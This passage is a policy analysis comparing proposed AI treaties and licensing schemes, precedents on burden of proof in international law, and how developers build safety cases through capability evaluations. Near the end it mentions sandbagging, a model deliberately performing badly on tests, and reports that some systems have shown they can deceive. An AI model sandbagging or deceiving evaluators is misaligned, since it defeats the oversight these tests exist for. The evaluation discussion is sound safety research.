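Only the last of these is close to an ordinary test. A regulator could pay skilled attackers and record how much time and money they needed, although someone might find a cheaper method soon afterwards. Nobody can list everything that a large model has learned, and tests alone cannot rule out deception. Miotti calls his criteria illustrative and concedes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". He finds this concerning and expects that companies will have to invent new methods, and until they do, his middle band would in effect be a ban.

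The treaty he wrote with Wasil sets a duty that developers could meet today, unlike the one described in *Taking control*. Under Article II, a developer in the middle band must show that it is "following appropriate regulations and safeguards", such as information security, third-party audits and probabilistic risk assessments. The article does not set a maximum risk, so a developer could commission an assessment, receive an alarming result and still comply, unless national law added a limit. Buhl and colleagues do not accept this kind of procedural compliance as a safety case.

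In MIRI's middle band, a developer must show that its training run stays within the limits. Article IV requires it to submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the compute before it starts. Inspectors then check that the run uses only techniques from an approved list, because a new technique might produce a much more capable model from the same compute. The developer does not have to argue that its model is safe, since the drafters set the compute cap below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous. It has to prove only that the run is under the cap, which is much easier to show and check.

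Article IV also allows exemptions, including for training runs above the cap. The coalition's technical body may exempt activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations if its director-general judges them safe and neither the United States nor China objects. This is the closest that MIRI's agreement comes to a licence based on safety, but the article does not specify what an applicant would have to show. If a company asked to train a large model for designing drugs, the director-general would have no standard for judging whether the model could also help someone design a pathogen.

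Barten's example of a risk limit for the Conditional AI Safety Treaty was 0.002 per cent per year, or one in 50,000, a figure he took from nuclear safety. Developers could continue with more general systems if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of the model was below the limit. The limit applies to each model, so the total risk would grow with the number of models. If a hundred models each just met the limit and their risks were independent, the chance of losing control of at least one would be about one in 500 per year. A treaty that aims to protect everyone would need a limit for all models together and some way of dividing it among developers.

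ControlAI's plan would let developers deploy a system only if they had a valid safety justification for it. A licensing authority would have to work out what makes a justification valid, a question Miotti admits the experts have no answer to.

### Who decides, and what silence means

Under *Taking control*, a regulator certified by a new international institution would judge a company's safety evidence, and the company could not train its model unless the regulator was convinced. Miotti calls the institution the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or surpasses people across most intellectual tasks. The compute-cap treaty has each state judge the evidence itself, and its sixth article commits the parties only to negotiate about an agency.

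An earlier MIRI draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had different rules for training runs in the middle band. It appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council that includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A developer would report a planned run in the middle band to the agency, and could start the run if the agency did not respond within 30 days. The agency could extend this period any number of times, though a state could appeal against excessive delay. The annotations describe this as requiring reporting but not approval.

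Article IV of the later agreement requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present at the training facility, so a run cannot proceed if they do not respond. Either side may refuse or demand changes. The two versions have the same thresholds and require nearly the same documents. But an overworked agency would let runs through under the earlier draft unless it extended the deadline, while overworked inspectors would delay them under the later one.

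Requiring two approvals makes a wrong approval less likely but a wrong refusal more likely. Suppose each inspectorate mistakenly approved 10 per cent of dangerous runs and refused 10 per cent of harmless ones, and their mistakes were independent. Both would approve a dangerous run only 1 per cent of the time, but at least one would refuse a harmless run 19 per cent of the time. In practice their mistakes would overlap, since both would work from the same list of approved techniques, so the protection would be weaker than this example suggests.

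An inspector could refuse a run without giving reasons, so China could block an American company's harmless run to hold back a competitor, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese company. The company's government could raise a dispute under Article XI, but the dispute would go to the Executive Council, which would initially consist of the same two states and act by consensus. If they disagreed, the run would remain blocked.

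MIRI's draft treaty applies the same default to hardware. Article VII requires owners to switch off any group of AI chips whose activity inspectors cannot verify, and Article VI halts production at any chip factory that the coalition cannot monitor. States and data centre owners would have to show where their chips are and what they are used for. They could do so with cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work, using existing methods or modest improvements on them, whereas proving that a new model is safe would take more than that.

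Most of the remaining articles are meant to prevent evasion of the cap. Articles VIII and IX restrict research that would produce more capable general models or make training harder to detect. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea but consider them necessary because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a training run at the cap would produce a model that takes about 8 × 10²⁵ operations today, or 81 times the cap. Article X covers whistleblowers and short-notice inspections of suspected sites. Article XV lets a state withdraw after twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently inoperable.

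Article XII would allow parties to impose sanctions on a state that ignored the rules and, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb facilities where they had credible evidence of work towards superintelligence. They could do this even to states that had never joined. The Executive Council would review each action afterwards. Under the presumption in Article II, an unauthorised run over the limits counts as evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence, so a missing permit could lead to an armed attack.

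The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has a milder penalty. In the 2025 review, a network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The institutes would bear the burden of proof until the pause, after which the developer would have to show that its model was safe enough to continue. Like the London scientists' proposal, the treaty would not stop a dangerous model that nobody had identified.

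### How a ban would end

The drafters have put much less work into the test for lifting a ban than into the ban itself. Article VI of the compute-cap treaty would allow the future agency to lift the cap once it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. The parties would also review the cap at least once a year.

*Taking control* proposes that MAGIC gather this evidence and be the only organisation in the world allowed to do such research. MAGIC would work out how to control advanced AI and, together with world leaders, decide whether it had succeeded. It would have no commercial rivals to rush it, but its scientists would be judging their own work, and their governments might be eager for the benefits. This is a conflict of interest, just as it would be for a company that helped judge its own evidence. An outside reviewer would be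 a sensible addition.

MIRI's agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last potentially for decades and suggest conditions for ending it, the details of which they leave open to debate:

- a strong field of research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, with a record of solving problems over many years
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
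- strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous models
- a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring.

Leaders might also want solutions to unemployment or the concentration of power. The first two conditions come close to a collective safety case, in which a whole research field, rather than a company, must convince others that its methods are reliable. But none of the conditions appears in the fifteen articles. Article XIV requires only that the Executive Council agree to an amendment. The United States and China could lift the halt without any evidence, or keep it after the scientists were satisfied. Other parties could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but would have no vote.

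Scher and colleagues see the consensus requirement as protection against pressure to loosen the limits, but it would also make the limits harder to tighten. The director-general can change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Either state could therefore veto a permanent lower cap, even if better algorithms made 10²⁴ operations enough to train a dangerous model. The earlier version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would have used a majority vote, making the limits easier to tighten or loosen. If only the minimum of ten council members attended and all voted, six could change the cap, possibly against the wishes of the countries that train the most powerful models. Those countries would be unlikely to join on such terms, and the drafters noted that states might not trust an international body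 with so much power.

The Future of Life Institute's statement would lift its prohibition only once there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be developed "safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. Public buy-in is a separate requirement from evidence of safety, so the people who would bear the risk could refuse even if scientists agreed it was small. The statement does not specify who would decide whether either condition had been met. Scientists could reach a consensus without a vote, as they have on climate change, but a company or government that wanted to proceed would have a strong incentive to claim consensus too early.

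*A Narrow Path* ties the end of its ban to scientific progress. Once the ban and international institutions were in place, states would develop a science of measuring intelligence, along with engineering methods that make AI safe by design. Only then would they build transformative AI under human control. ControlAI estimates that states need twenty years to prepare, but the passage of that time would not by itself prove that AI is safe.

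The table sets the proposals side by side.

| Proposal | Trigger | What someone must show | Judge | If nothing is shown | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, *Taking control* | Compute above a "danger threshold"; cap at 10²⁴ | Extinction risk is acceptably low | Regulator certified by MAGIC | No training | Below the cap, convince the regulator; above it, only MAGIC may build |
| Compute-cap treaty | 10²¹ operations; cap at 10²⁴ | Developer follows suitable rules and safeguards | Each state | Left to national law | Future agency has compelling evidence that it can build human-level AI safely |
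| Earlier MIRI draft, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 10²² operations; cap at 10²⁴ | Run stays within the limits | International agency | Agency may refuse; 30 days' silence is approval | Majority vote of a 15-member council |
| MIRI's agreement, Scher and colleagues | 10²² operations; cap at 10²⁴ | Run stays within the limits and uses approved techniques | US and Chinese inspectors | No training | Both states agree |
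| *A Narrow Path* | Banned abilities; licences for other powerful systems | Valid safety justification | Licensing authorities | No licence | States develop the science to control advanced AI |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Institutes find AI too close to loss of control | Risk is below a limit, such as 0.002 per cent per year | AI safety institutes and regulators | Training halts | Developer shows that its model meets the limit |
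| Superintelligence statement | Development of superintelligence | Development will be safe and controllable | Scientists and the public | Prohibition continues | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |

### Licence or moratorium

The main disagreement is over whether a single developer should be able to end the restriction on its own work. A licence lets it do so by satisfying a regulator, whereas under a moratorium only a decision by states or a wider consensus would reopen the activity for anyone. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty works as a licence once its alarm is triggered, and the Venice statement by the IDAIS scientists also falls into this category. The superintelligence statement is a moratorium, as is MIRI's agreement for anything above the cap. Miotti's proposals and *A Narrow Path* use a licence for weaker systems and a moratorium for stronger ones.

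Supporters of licences want to keep the benefits of AI that can be shown to be safe. Barten stressed that his treaty would not affect existing systems or future AI for single tasks. A licence also gives companies a reason to look for evidence of safety, since a company that finds it can go to market. Miotti compares the licence with companies' voluntary responsible scaling policies, under which they test models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards as those abilities appear. In his view, such policies treat a model as safe until auditors find a danger, and the auditors have no complete list of dangers to look for. A licence would at least stop companies from benefiting from gaps in the auditors' knowledge.

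Supporters of a moratorium reply that a licensing authority would know no more than the company. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". An official who cannot tell a good argument from a bad one might approve a bad one, especially with billions of dollars at stake. Scher and colleagues also want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards states would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

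Supporters of licensing can answer that if nobody can produce good evidence, an honest regulator will issue no licences, which has the same result as a moratorium. This is true only while the regulator holds firm. The two systems differ when a company claims to have found the evidence and asks one authority to accept it. If there were several national authorities, the company could also apply to the most lenient one, unless the treaty required the others to agree.

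A more serious objection is that the moratorium could slow the research needed before it can be lifted. Some safety researchers who favour continued development under strict control argue that more capable models are useful as experimental subjects and research assistants, and that a ban on improving algorithms would also hinder alignment work. They also doubt that a halt would last for decades, since a state could withdraw or cheat. If it collapsed after ten years, the world might have more chips and little more knowledge of how to control AI.

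Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement might fail and that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against that of abandoning the halt. But they consider it an irresponsible gamble to rely on AI to solve alignment, because systems strong enough to solve it might already be too dangerous to trust, and weaker ones might not solve it. They do leave room for some safety research on larger models, since Article IV allows exemptions for safety evaluations above the cap. How much the two sides still disagreed in practice would depend on how often the director-general granted these exemptions and whether either state vetoed them.

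A moratorium with conditions for lifting it is a kind of duty to demonstrate safety. Stuart Russell, who signed the superintelligence statement, described its proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. But the burden would fall jointly on everyone who wanted superintelligence. Suppose a company discovered a reliable way to prove its models were safe. Under a licence, it could submit the proof and begin training, perhaps years ahead of its competitors. Under MIRI's agreement, it would have to persuade Washington and Beijing to raise the cap, and its competitors could then train too. The company would therefore have less reason to pay for the research, and governments would probably have to fund it.

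## Earlier international rules that put the burden on the party wishing to act

Long before anyone proposed an AI treaty, states argued over who had to prove that a dangerous activity was safe. These disputes concerned nuclear tests, factories on shared rivers, waste dumped at sea and hidden weapons. In some of them, one side had to prove a negative. The outcomes suggest how a duty to demonstrate safety might work between states.

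### The default in court

In court cases between states, the burden of proof normally falls on the state that asserts a fact, so a state that complains about its neighbour's factory has to show that the factory does harm.

New Zealand tried to reverse this rule in 1995, after France announced a final series of eight underground nuclear tests at Mururoa and Fangataufa, two Pacific atolls where it had already exploded 134 devices underground. New Zealand argued in its *Request for an Examination of the Situation* (1995) that a complainant who had to prove future damage might succeed only after the damage was irreversible. It wanted France to prove, before testing, that no radioactive material would enter the sea. France also controlled the evidence, since no independent scientist had ever visited Fangataufa.

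Under the standard New Zealand proposed, the tests could go ahead only if an environmental assessment found no risk of contamination. New Zealand also argued that every test carried some risk of an accidental escape, so France could not have met the standard. For its own claims, New Zealand asked for a much lighter standard, prima facie evidence, which is enough unless the other side rebuts it. The Beijing scientists' "will not" wording, read literally, also sets a standard that cannot be met.

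In the International Court of Justice's *Request for an Examination of the Situation in Accordance with Paragraph 63* (1995), the judges dismissed New Zealand's request by twelve votes to three because it sought to reopen a 1974 judgment that covered only tests in the atmosphere. They never ruled on the burden of proof, so Judge Weeramantry's argument for reversing it remains a dissent. A dissenting opinion published by the International Court of Justice (1995) explained that New Zealand could not start a new case because France had withdrawn the consent on which the first one rested. An AI agreement that let governments withdraw consent in the same way could place the burden on developers' governments and still leave other states with nowhere to complain.

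An earlier stage of the dispute offers a more useful model. In 1973, New Zealand asked for an interim order against French tests in the atmosphere. The Court told France to avoid tests that would cause fallout in New Zealand because the available information did not exclude damage there, and it did not require proof of harm. An AI agreement could use a similarly low standard for a short pause while evaluators gather evidence, and a higher one for a lasting ban. But France ignored the order and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974.

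Argentina complained about a pulp mill that Uruguay had allowed on the river between them. It argued that the 1975 treaty governing the river took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay had to prove that the mill would not cause significant damage. The International Court of Justice (2010) held that precaution might help in interpreting the treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. It also found that the treaty did not divide the burden equally between the two countries.

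Argentina then lost on pollution because it could not show that the mill had caused the harm. Algae had spread across the river in February 2009, and both sides agreed that the water was rich in nutrients. But the mill released only about 15 of the roughly 19,000 tonnes of phosphorus that entered the river each year, and Uruguay suggested that sewage from a town that hosts a carnival was a likelier cause. The Court was not satisfied that the mill had caused the algae to spread.

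Reversing the burden of proof would probably not have changed the finding on phosphorus, since the mill's waste water was well within the legal limit. It might have mattered for nonylphenols, industrial chemicals that Argentina had found in the river near the mill. Argentina had no clear evidence that they came from the mill, while Uruguay relied on sworn statements by company officials that the mill had never used them. If Uruguay had carried the burden, the judges would have had to decide whether those statements were enough. A regulator would face the same question if a developer's main evidence was its own account of how it had trained a model.

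The judgment is also vague about the standard of proof. In different passages, the Court looked for "clear", "sufficient" and "conclusive" evidence without explaining whether these meant different things. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof*, a 2022 study of the Court's case law, distinguishes three standards, among them prima facie evidence and a preponderance of the evidence. If an AI agreement said only that developers must "convincingly demonstrate" safety, a court could choose among standards that differ at least as much as these two.

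The Court did enforce a delay, finding that Uruguay broke the treaty by authorising construction before the negotiation period had ended. Once that period ended, Uruguay could build at its own risk without the consent of Argentina or the Court. Uruguay could also have gone ahead if Argentina had not replied to a notification within 180 days, much as a developer could under the 30-day rule in MIRI's earlier draft. In *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade*, the judge criticised his colleagues for passing over the principles of prevention and precaution, which both sides had invoked.

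The default has an exception for facts that only one side can document. In *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo*, also from 2010, the International Court of Justice held that the burden of proof depends on the type of fact in dispute. Guinea claimed that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had denied a Guinean citizen certain legal safeguards. According to a later African ruling in the IHRDA case-law database, which quotes the judgment, an applicant cannot generally be expected to prove that an authority failed to do something, because the authority can usually show what it did.

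This supports requiring developers to produce their test records. It gives weaker support for requiring them to prove a model safe, because the Congolese authorities only had to document their own past conduct, while a developer would have to predict what a model will do. An AI agreement that mentions only precaution would therefore probably leave the burden with whoever alleged danger. To place it on developers, the drafters would have to say so explicitly.

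### The World Charter for Nature

The UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982) explicitly puts the burden on the party wishing to act, though it is not binding. Paragraph 11 sets requirements according to how much harm an activity might do. People must avoid activities likely to cause irreversible damage to nature. Under paragraph 11(b), an "exhaustive examination" must come before any activity likely to pose a significant risk, and its proponents must demonstrate that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. Activities that might merely disturb nature need an assessment of their consequences.

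The first rule resembles a red line, and the second resembles a duty to demonstrate safety. Paragraph 11(b) is in one way more lenient than most AI proposals, because it requires an activity's proponents to show that the benefits are greater than the damage. Wasil and colleagues would instead have regulators set a limit on risk that applies however useful the model is. Under the Charter, a company that expected its model to cure several diseases could argue that a sizeable risk was worth taking.

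The paragraph then removes most of this freedom by adding that activities should not proceed where their potential harmful effects "are not fully understood". Nobody fully understands the effects of a new frontier model, so if states applied the same words to AI, they would rarely get to compare benefits and damage. The drafters made this clause weaker than the proponents' duty by using "should" instead of "shall". A binding text would have to specify how much understanding is enough.

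Proponents of an activity do not have to demonstrate anything until someone has established that it is likely to pose a significant risk, so the burden at this first step falls on whoever is worried about it. Early-warning thresholds for AI have the same problem when developers run the tests that determine whether their models have reached them.

The UN General Assembly adopted the Charter by 111 votes to 1, with the United States against and 18 states abstaining. Such a resolution does not bind states as a treaty does, and a state that ignores it faces no penalty. The large majority shows that governments could accept the principle when it had few consequences for them.

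### The London Protocol

States went further in regulating waste dumped at sea. The London Convention of 1972 banned dumping blacklisted substances and let governments issue permits for the rest. The London Protocol of 1996, which took effect in March 2006, replaced the blacklist with a list of what parties may permit and banned dumping anything else (UK Government, *1996 Protocol to the Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution*, 2016). LegaCarta's treaty summary, *Protocol to the Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping*, describes this change as a major shift in approach.

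Article 4 requires parties to prohibit the dumping of any waste not listed in Annex 1. The annex includes mud dredged from harbours, fish waste, old ships and platforms, inert rock, and natural organic material. Steel and concrete items qualify only where people have no practical alternative, as on some small islands. Parties later added carbon dioxide captured for storage under the seabed, and in 2022 they voted to remove sewage sludge. Listed waste still cannot be dumped if it is more than negligibly radioactive.

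A place on the list only allows someone to apply for a permit. Under Annex 2, the assessment has these steps:

1. **Prevention.** The applicant explains where the waste comes from and whether it could produce less of it.
2. **Alternatives.** The authority considers reuse, recycling, treatment and disposal on land. It must refuse a permit if the applicant could reuse, recycle or treat the waste without undue risk or disproportionate cost.
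3. **Description.** The applicant describes the waste's chemical, physical and biological properties. If the description is too poor for a proper assessment, nobody may dump the waste.
4. **Screening.** The authority compares the contents with national limits. Waste above an upper limit may not go into the sea unless treatment makes it acceptable. A country may also set a lower limit, below which waste raises little concern, and waste between the two needs closer study.
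5. **Site.** The applicant and the authority examine the proposed location, including its currents, seabed life and other uses.
6. **Prediction.** The assessment produces an "impact hypothesis", a short statement of the expected effects, as a basis for deciding on the permit.
7. **Monitoring.** The permit sets conditions, and later measurements check whether the holder met them and whether the prediction was right.

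The third step deals with missing evidence more clearly than the AI drafts do. A waste with unknown properties must stay on land, even if the authority has not shown that it is toxic. The sixth and seventh steps resemble the Ditchley scientists' request that developers predict how their models will behave, but they also tie the prediction to a permit that the authority can review.

The second step has no close equivalent in the AI proposals, under which regulators would check whether a model is safe enough but not whether anyone needs it. A regulator that copied the Protocol could refuse a licence for a large general model if a smaller one, trained only on medical images, would do the same job at reasonable cost. This would improve safety without requiring the regulator to measure danger precisely. It would also involve the regulator in commercial decisions that most governments leave to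 companies.

The Protocol requires the authority to have enough information to judge the likely effects of dumping, not certainty that the sea will be unharmed. Applicants can meet this standard for harbour mud because laboratories can analyse samples and ports have dumped mud for long enough to know roughly what it does. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, would be applying to do something new. If an AI agreement had a list of permitted models, those for weather forecasting and reading medical images might qualify, but the general models that companies most want to build would not be on it.

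In 2013, the parties tried to extend their approach to marine geoengineering, which was still experimental. The term means deliberate interference with the ocean, for instance to slow climate change. *Guidance for National Implementation*, a 2017 guide from the IMO, the UN's shipping agency, includes the text of the amendment, which would require parties to prohibit fertilising the ocean to grow plankton, except for legitimate scientific research that had passed an assessment. A decade later, too few parties had accepted the amendment for it to take effect. An AI agreement that relied on amendments to keep up with new models could fall behind in the same way.

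### Iraq's missing weapons

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under inspection, and Iraq had to prove that it had done so. Inspectors destroyed large stocks but left in 1998 with questions unanswered. In November 2002, the Council adopted resolution 1441, which gave Iraq 30 days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of those programmes. False statements or omissions, together with a failure to cooperate, would count as a further "material breach" of its obligations.

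Inspectors could enter any site without notice and interview people in private. In December 2002, Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages. Hans Blix, who led the chemical, biological and missile inspections, told the Security Council in January 2003 that it seemed to contain little new evidence. One Iraqi document suggested that the country had used 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had claimed. Those bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, which was unaccounted for.

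Blix told the Council in February that "one must not jump to the conclusion" that Iraq's unaccounted-for weapons material existed, but that he could not exclude the possibility. Iraq offered to analyse the soil where it said it had poured away its anthrax. Blix replied that even a good measurement of what lay in the ground would not establish how much Iraq had originally made.

Inspectors could reach firmer conclusions about nuclear weapons than about anthrax. In March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reported that three months of inspections had produced no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Making fuel for a bomb takes large equipment that is difficult to hide, whereas anthrax needs much less space, and the agency had dismantled most of Iraq's nuclear equipment during the 1990s. Blix estimated that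 the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, but the inspectors left later in March and a US-led coalition invaded.

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles, only a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions. It concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and ended its nuclear programme the same year. Because Iraq had destroyed the weapons without inspectors and kept poor records, it could not later prove its largely true claim that it had disarmed. The team also judged that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to believe he might still have such weapons, which gave him a reason not to clear up the doubt.

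A party's failure to prove its innocence is weak evidence of guilt when innocent parties often fail too. Suppose that before the declaration an observer thought Iraq was as likely to have hidden weapons as not. A guilty Iraq would fail to account for everything 95 per cent of the time, and an innocent Iraq with bad records would fail 80 per cent of the time. After the failure, the probability of hidden weapons rises from 50 to 54 per cent. That increase might justify more inspections, but it is a poor basis for war.

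South Africa was in a much better position in 1993, when it revealed that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. It gave the IAEA access to its sites and to the production records of its enrichment plant. Inspectors compared the uranium the plant had made with what remained and found no sign that South Africa had kept any back.

An AI agreement should therefore require developers to keep records from the start. If a company had deleted a model before anyone asked about it, inspectors could check the company's account of it only against logs and test results from the time. The agreement should also treat a developer's failure to prove a model safe differently from a finding that the model is dangerous, particularly if the agreement allows armed force, as MIRI's later draft does.

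### The broader conclusion

The IAEA regularly makes a finding that comes close to proof of absence. It verifies that states without nuclear weapons do not use their civilian nuclear material to make them. For some of these states, it draws the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, after finding no indication that the state diverted declared material or had undeclared material or activities.

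The International Atomic Energy Agency began looking more thoroughly for undeclared nuclear activities because of Iraq. Before 1991, its inspectors accurately checked the sites Iraq declared, but Iraq was secretly working on enriching uranium elsewhere. In 1997, the agency adopted a model for an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. A state must have such a protocol in force, alongside its ordinary safeguards agreement, before the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities.

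A plant's operator first accounts for its nuclear material by adding what enters to the opening stock, subtracting what leaves and comparing the result with what is there. Inspectors take their own measurements and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. Under an additional protocol, a state must also declare activities such as uranium mining, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and certain research. Inspectors can usually visit the relevant places with 24 hours' notice, and sometimes with two hours' notice. They wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles, since enriching uranium leaves traces that are difficult to remove.

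Analysts then compare all this with satellite images, trade data and published research to check whether the evidence is consistent with the state's declarations. If a country reported no enrichment work but had bought specialised centrifuge parts, the agency would ask it to explain the purchase. The agency reaches a judgement about the state as a whole, which it reviews every year.

A finding of "no indication" does not prove that nothing exists, and its strength as evidence depends on how likely the inspectors were to find something. A clean result is strong evidence if they would have found a hidden plant nine times out of ten, but it shows little if they visited only buildings the state chose. So for states without an additional protocol, the agency limits its usual conclusion to declared material.

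The agency also has a middle category, which was not available to Iraq. It has drawn the broader conclusion for a little over half of the roughly 135 states with both agreements in force. It is still evaluating the others, and meanwhile reports that their declared material remained in peaceful use. These states are not in breach simply because the evaluation is unfinished. An AI agreement could give developers a similar status, allowing them to keep running existing models but not to train larger ones until evaluators reach a conclusion.

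Inspectors would need access to more than the model an AI developer submits for testing. To find out whether the developer has a stronger model that it did not report, they would need computing records, electricity data and interviews with staff.

### What can be counted

Even nuclear accounting is inexact. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb. If a plant handled 8,000 kilograms a year and measured it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty would be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and samples. But they at least know what to measure, and physics determines how much of it a weapon requires.

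Eight kilograms is the amount of plutonium defined as a concern, but dangerous capabilities have no comparable quantity. Nobody can define how much biological knowledge makes a model dangerous. Stealing plutonium also shrinks the stock, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original unchanged. A stored model can become more dangerous when someone finds a better way of prompting it, while plutonium in a sealed store does not become more useful for weapons.

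The comparison with nuclear safeguards works better for computing equipment than for what models can do. If states monitored chips and data centres as MIRI proposes, inspectors might conclude that they had found no indication of an undeclared large training run, much as the IAEA does for undeclared enrichment. That conclusion would support a treaty limit on training compute, but it would not show what a declared model could do.

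## How a developer argues that a model lacks a dangerous capability

Evaluators have to test a model to learn what it can do, and developers use the results to argue that it is safe. In 2024, most frontier developers relied on the inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, often without stating it explicitly. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the argument's general structure, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works it out in detail for cyberattacks.

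### The inference

The core of the argument has three lines:

1. If the model had the ability, this testing effort would have shown it.
2. The effort did not show it.
3. So the model probably lacks the ability.

The developer then adds that nobody could use the model to cause the harm unless it had that ability, and concludes that the model probably cannot cause the harm.

A reviewer can check line 2 by reading the test logs. Line 1 is harder to establish, because it is a claim about what would have happened if the model had been different. Suppose a tester asks a model once for help with a cyberattack, receives a refusal and stops. The test did not show the ability, but it probably would not have shown it in a very capable model either, so it is almost no evidence that the model lacks the ability.

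When tests find no sign of a dangerous ability, the strength of the evidence that the model lacks it depends on how likely the tests were to detect it, as with a nuclear inspection that finds nothing. Suppose a regulator initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the model has the ability, and that the tests never detect the ability in a model that lacks it. If the tests would detect the ability 95 times in 100, a clean result lowers the probability to about 5 per cent. If they would detect it only half the time, the probability falls to about 33 per cent.

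The same tests also provide weaker evidence as models improve, so testing that met a strict standard one year could fall well short of it the next. If the previous model came close to having the ability, the regulator might start with a 90 per cent estimate that its successor has it. If tests that detect the ability 95 times in 100 then found nothing, there would still be a 31 per cent chance that the model has it.

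Showing that a model has a dangerous capability is much easier than showing that it lacks one. Clymer and colleagues point out that a developer can do it by having the model succeed at a range of test tasks.

### From the harm to a test

Goemans and colleagues start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divide it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. They define "unacceptable" in words because they think test results cannot yet support a reliable number. A regulator who adopted the numerical limits that Wasil and colleagues proposed would therefore need some other way to turn test scores into a probability.

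Goemans and colleagues separate familiar kinds of attack from novel ones. Developers can list the familiar kinds and test for them, but they cannot write a test for an attack nobody has imagined. Goemans and colleagues would have the developer watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case if one appeared, and take the model offline in an emergency. This part of the case depends on how well the developer reacts, even though the overall claim is that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Harm could come faster than the response, and a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

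For familiar attacks, the developer describes a set of risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person with a technical background but little knowledge of security uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. This harm requires the AI model to raise the person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. If it cannot, the developer can set this risk model aside.

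Goemans and colleagues propose that developers test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated abilities, because a model that cannot help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with difficult ones. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that AI systems acquire abilities in roughly the same order as people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, has evidence against this assumption. Its May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard. A model could therefore fail tests of basic skills and still help an expert with one difficult step, so a careful developer would also test some of the harder risk models.

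Developers cannot test for the real harm, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that a model should fail if it lacks the dangerous ability. In cybersecurity, these are often capture-the-flag exercises, in which a person or model has to find a hidden string of text in a practice system. A computer can mark them by checking whether the string was found. Clymer and colleagues give a biological weapons example in which the proxy is a set of questions about weapon development and the warning sign is a score above 50 per cent.

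The developer also has to show that the proxy tasks support its conclusion. According to Goemans and colleagues, failure on the tasks must imply that the risk model is of no concern, and the scores must correspond to what real people can do. To calibrate the scores, testers could have non-experts and apprentices attempt the same tasks with only an internet search. But volunteers may try less hard than a criminal would, so the calibration could be wrong. A developer that wants to release its model also has a reason to choose tasks that the model does badly on, so Goemans and colleagues suggest that outsiders check the selection.

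### Drawing out the best performance

Line 1 of the argument also assumes good elicitation. How hard the testers have to try depends on the attacker in the risk model. A novice may only type questions into a chat window, while a skilled criminal may build software around the model, called scaffolding, that lets it use tools, keep notes and retry after a mistake. A developer could rule out that the model helps the novice and still know little about whether it helps the criminal.

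Goemans and colleagues propose that when the concern is the most capable attackers, testers should try many prompts, give the model tools and scaffolding, and train it further on relevant examples. Testers should stop only when no known method is likely to improve the model's performance by much. An independent reviewer should then read the records, including transcripts of individual attempts.

Clymer and colleagues considered supervised fine-tuning the best available check. Human testers solve the proxy tasks, then train the model further on their solutions. If the model still cannot do the tasks, this is strong evidence that it lacks the ability, at least by the methods the testers demonstrated. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, gives weaker evidence when it fails, because the model may never find an approach that works.

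Fine-tuning also gives some protection against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of this, but the scientists who met in Shanghai the following year judged that some systems had already shown they could deceive, so a developer writing a case today would have to say more about sandbagging. Clymer and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have a poor understanding of when fine-tuning succeeds in bringing out an ability.

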